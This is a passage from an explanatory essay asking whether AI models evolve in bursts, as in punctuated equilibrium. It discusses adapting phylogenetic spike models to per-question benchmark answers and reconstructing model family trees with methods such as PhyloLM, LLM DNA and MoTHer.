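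Some of the 99% may also come from the choice of traits. The researchers point out that traits such as having a shell and the shell's shape depend on each other, so they change together. And palaeontologists can recognise extinct species only by their form, so if a species split in two without a visible change, the fossils would probably all get the same name and the split would be missing from the data.

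The enzymes are not an independent test. Douglas had already concluded that they evolved in fast bursts, and this led his team to the question, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees*. The researchers also tried the method on 11 standard DNA datasets and found evidence for spikes in five, evidence against them in three and no clear result in the other three. In the five with spikes, splits accounted for 9% to 66% of the change. Hunt, who wasn't involved, told the magazine that there are probably hundreds of fossil datasets on which researchers could still try the model.

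Bursts of change at branching points seem to occur in some evolving systems but not in others, so we can't assume they occur in AI just because they are common elsewhere.

### Test questions as inherited traits

The spike model can't use percentage scores, but it could use the individual answers used to calculate them. Each test question would be a character with two states, right and wrong, and each AI model would have a list of these states, like a species with a list of traits.

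A tree of this kind could distinguish a jump from a change of pace, which is hard to do with a score history. Suppose models in one line change their answers to 5% of a test's questions each year, and their developer then starts a separate line of reasoning models. After six months, the first reasoning model differs from the common ancestor on 14.5% of the questions. This could be a burst of 12% at the split plus 2.5% of ordinary change, or steady change at 29% a year. Six months later, the next model in the line should differ from the ancestor on about 17% of the questions in the first case and 29% in the second (ignoring answers that change back).

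In the formula, the burst is s and the faster pace is a higher r, but Douglas and colleagues draw r separately for each branch, so a faster pace on one branch doesn't carry over to the next. To represent a lasting change of pace, the model would need rates that descendants inherit. Such models exist for gradual change, and Douglas and colleagues mention combining them with stubs as future work.

The number of questions is another limit. The simulations suggest that a benchmark with 43 problems, like FrontierMath Tier 4, would rarely give a clear result unless the spikes were large. A benchmark with 400 questions might, but only if the questions were fairly independent. Questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong would add little.

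Test answers also change mostly in one direction, from wrong to right. Butler and colleagues faced a similar problem with genetic marks that can't revert once they have changed, and used a statistical model of one-way change. For AI models, an analyst would have to allow the reverse change but make it less likely. The analyst would also need repeated runs, because an AI model may answer the same question differently on different attempts.

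Even then, the spike model would count every changed answer, whether or not the change was an improvement. If a new model solves 50 questions that its predecessor failed, and fails 50 that its predecessor solved, its score stays the same but the spike model counts 100 changes. Anyone who found a burst would still have to check whether the new answers were better.

### Reading a family tree from a model's answers

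The method also needs a family tree, or at least data from which to infer one. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, took an early step by borrowing a method from population genetics. They gave each model the beginnings of 128 lines of text and had it continue each one 32 times. A beginning plays the role of a gene, and the different continuations are its variants. The similarity of two models is

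S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of attempts in which each model produced a given continuation, and the sums run over all beginnings and continuations. If one model continues a line with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while another does so 60% and 40% of the time, their similarity on that line is 0.94. The negative logarithm of S serves as the distance between two models, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

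Yax and colleagues tested this on five models derived from an open model made by the French company Mistral. The five models' real ancestry was public, and the method recovered the correct tree. When they used code instead of mathematical text, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place. They then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models and mostly recovered the known families.

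The distances also predicted benchmark scores. Because scores within a family can be highly correlated, the researchers trained their predictor on all families but one and tested it on the remaining one. On average, it explained about 48% of the differences in scores on six benchmarks. This is a good result for a method that uses no benchmark questions, though about half of the differences remain unexplained.

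But models that give similar answers don't necessarily share an ancestor. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models ended up close together in the tree. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, since each was trained on a version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

Later work has tried to add direction and time. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree from differences in how models behave and places the root halfway between the two most distant models. The tree roughly reproduces the order in which models appeared, and its longer branches suggest that the Qwen and Gemma families evolved faster than Llama. But this way of placing the root works best if all lineages change at similar rates, so it is an unreliable basis for comparing their speeds.

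*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that PhyloLM's trees have no root and show every model at the tip of a branch, so they don't show which model came from which. Without a root, the older test for bursts can't count the splits on each path. The MoTHer method recovers the direction of descent, but it needs the models' weights (the numbers inside the network), which developers of closed models keep secret.

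For open models, recorded ancestry may be more useful than inferred ancestry. Laufer and colleagues used the family trees available on Hugging Face to trace how models' traits pass to their descendants and change. Combining such trees with the models' answers to individual test questions would provide most of what is needed to test for bursts.

However, no published study appears to have applied either the older test or the spike model to AI benchmark results.

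### Several parents and hidden parents

In a family tree, every lineage has one parent, but AI models often have more. Developers can merge two models by combining their weights, or distil one model into another by training the second on the first's answers. A model may therefore start from one company's network and learn much of its behaviour from another company's model.

Makers of other technologies copy from each other too. *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution* (Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues) describes a family tree of cornets, the brass instruments. Most features passed from one design to its successor, but borrowing from other lines was much more common than in many biological systems. Borrowing could easily look like a burst of change. If a model learned to solve 60 new questions from a competitor's answers, a tree that gives each model only one parent would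 have to place all 60 changes on that model's own branch.

The models that set records mostly come from closed companies, which rarely publish which earlier model each one was developed from. Inferring ancestry is also harder for closed models, because most are available only through a chat interface that adds its own text to the prompt, so they don't all receive the same input. Yax and colleagues could treat only 14 of their 45 closed models like the open ones. A study based on recorded ancestry would therefore cover mainly open models, and its results might not hold for the leading ones.

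Companies also test versions that they never release, as Meta did before Llama 4. These versions resemble stubs, but the spike model assumes that lineages drop out of the data by chance, whereas companies choose which versions to publish partly by their scores. The model also assumes that lineages split at a constant rate, but the number of releases has grown over the years.

Yax and colleagues warn that the ancestors of AI models are often still among the models tested, while common ancestors in biology are usually extinct. But Douglas and colleagues allow for ancestors in the data, because fossils can include them, so this difference is less serious than it first appears. An old model with a known release date could take the place of a dated fossil.

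### A release is not a species

A species can change for as long as it exists, but a released model's weights are fixed. If we counted every release as a new species, 100% of change would therefore happen at splits between species. That figure would be higher than the one for cephalopods, but only because of how we had defined a species.

A more sensible unit is a line of development, with releases as samples taken along it. A split would then occur only when a developer continues two lines from the same model, such as a small fast one and a large slow one. Identifying splits would still require judgement, because thousands of people may make slightly different versions of a popular open model, and each could count as a new line or just a variant, like an individual within a species.

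Living species have all had the same amount of time to change, but a model from 2026 has a longer history than one from 2023 and probably more splits behind it. A plot of change against splits for models of different ages would show more change in models with more splits, even if all change were gradual. The analysis therefore has to include dates, as the spike model does.

### A name for the pattern and a name for the theory

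Until somebody runs such a test, "punctuated equilibrium" in AI is mostly an analogy. In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution*, Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues (2024) warn that using the idea as a metaphor risks repeating old debates. They recommend calling any step-like pattern "punctuated evolution" and reserving "punctuated equilibria" for the theory about fossils. Their advice carries some weight because Niles Eldredge, who proposed that theory with Stephen Jay Gould, is a co-author.

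By this rule, the papers that find punctuated equilibrium in AI, such as Spiro's count of new architectures, could at most claim punctuated evolution. Even that broader term can obscure the difference between frequent splitting and large changes at each split. *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution*, which Eldredge co-wrote, cites a family tree of programming languages as strong evidence for the pattern. In that tree, new languages appeared in bursts and some branches changed faster than others. But a burst of new languages doesn't show that a language changed most when it split from its parent. Similarly, many new AI models could appear in a year without any of them being much better than the last.
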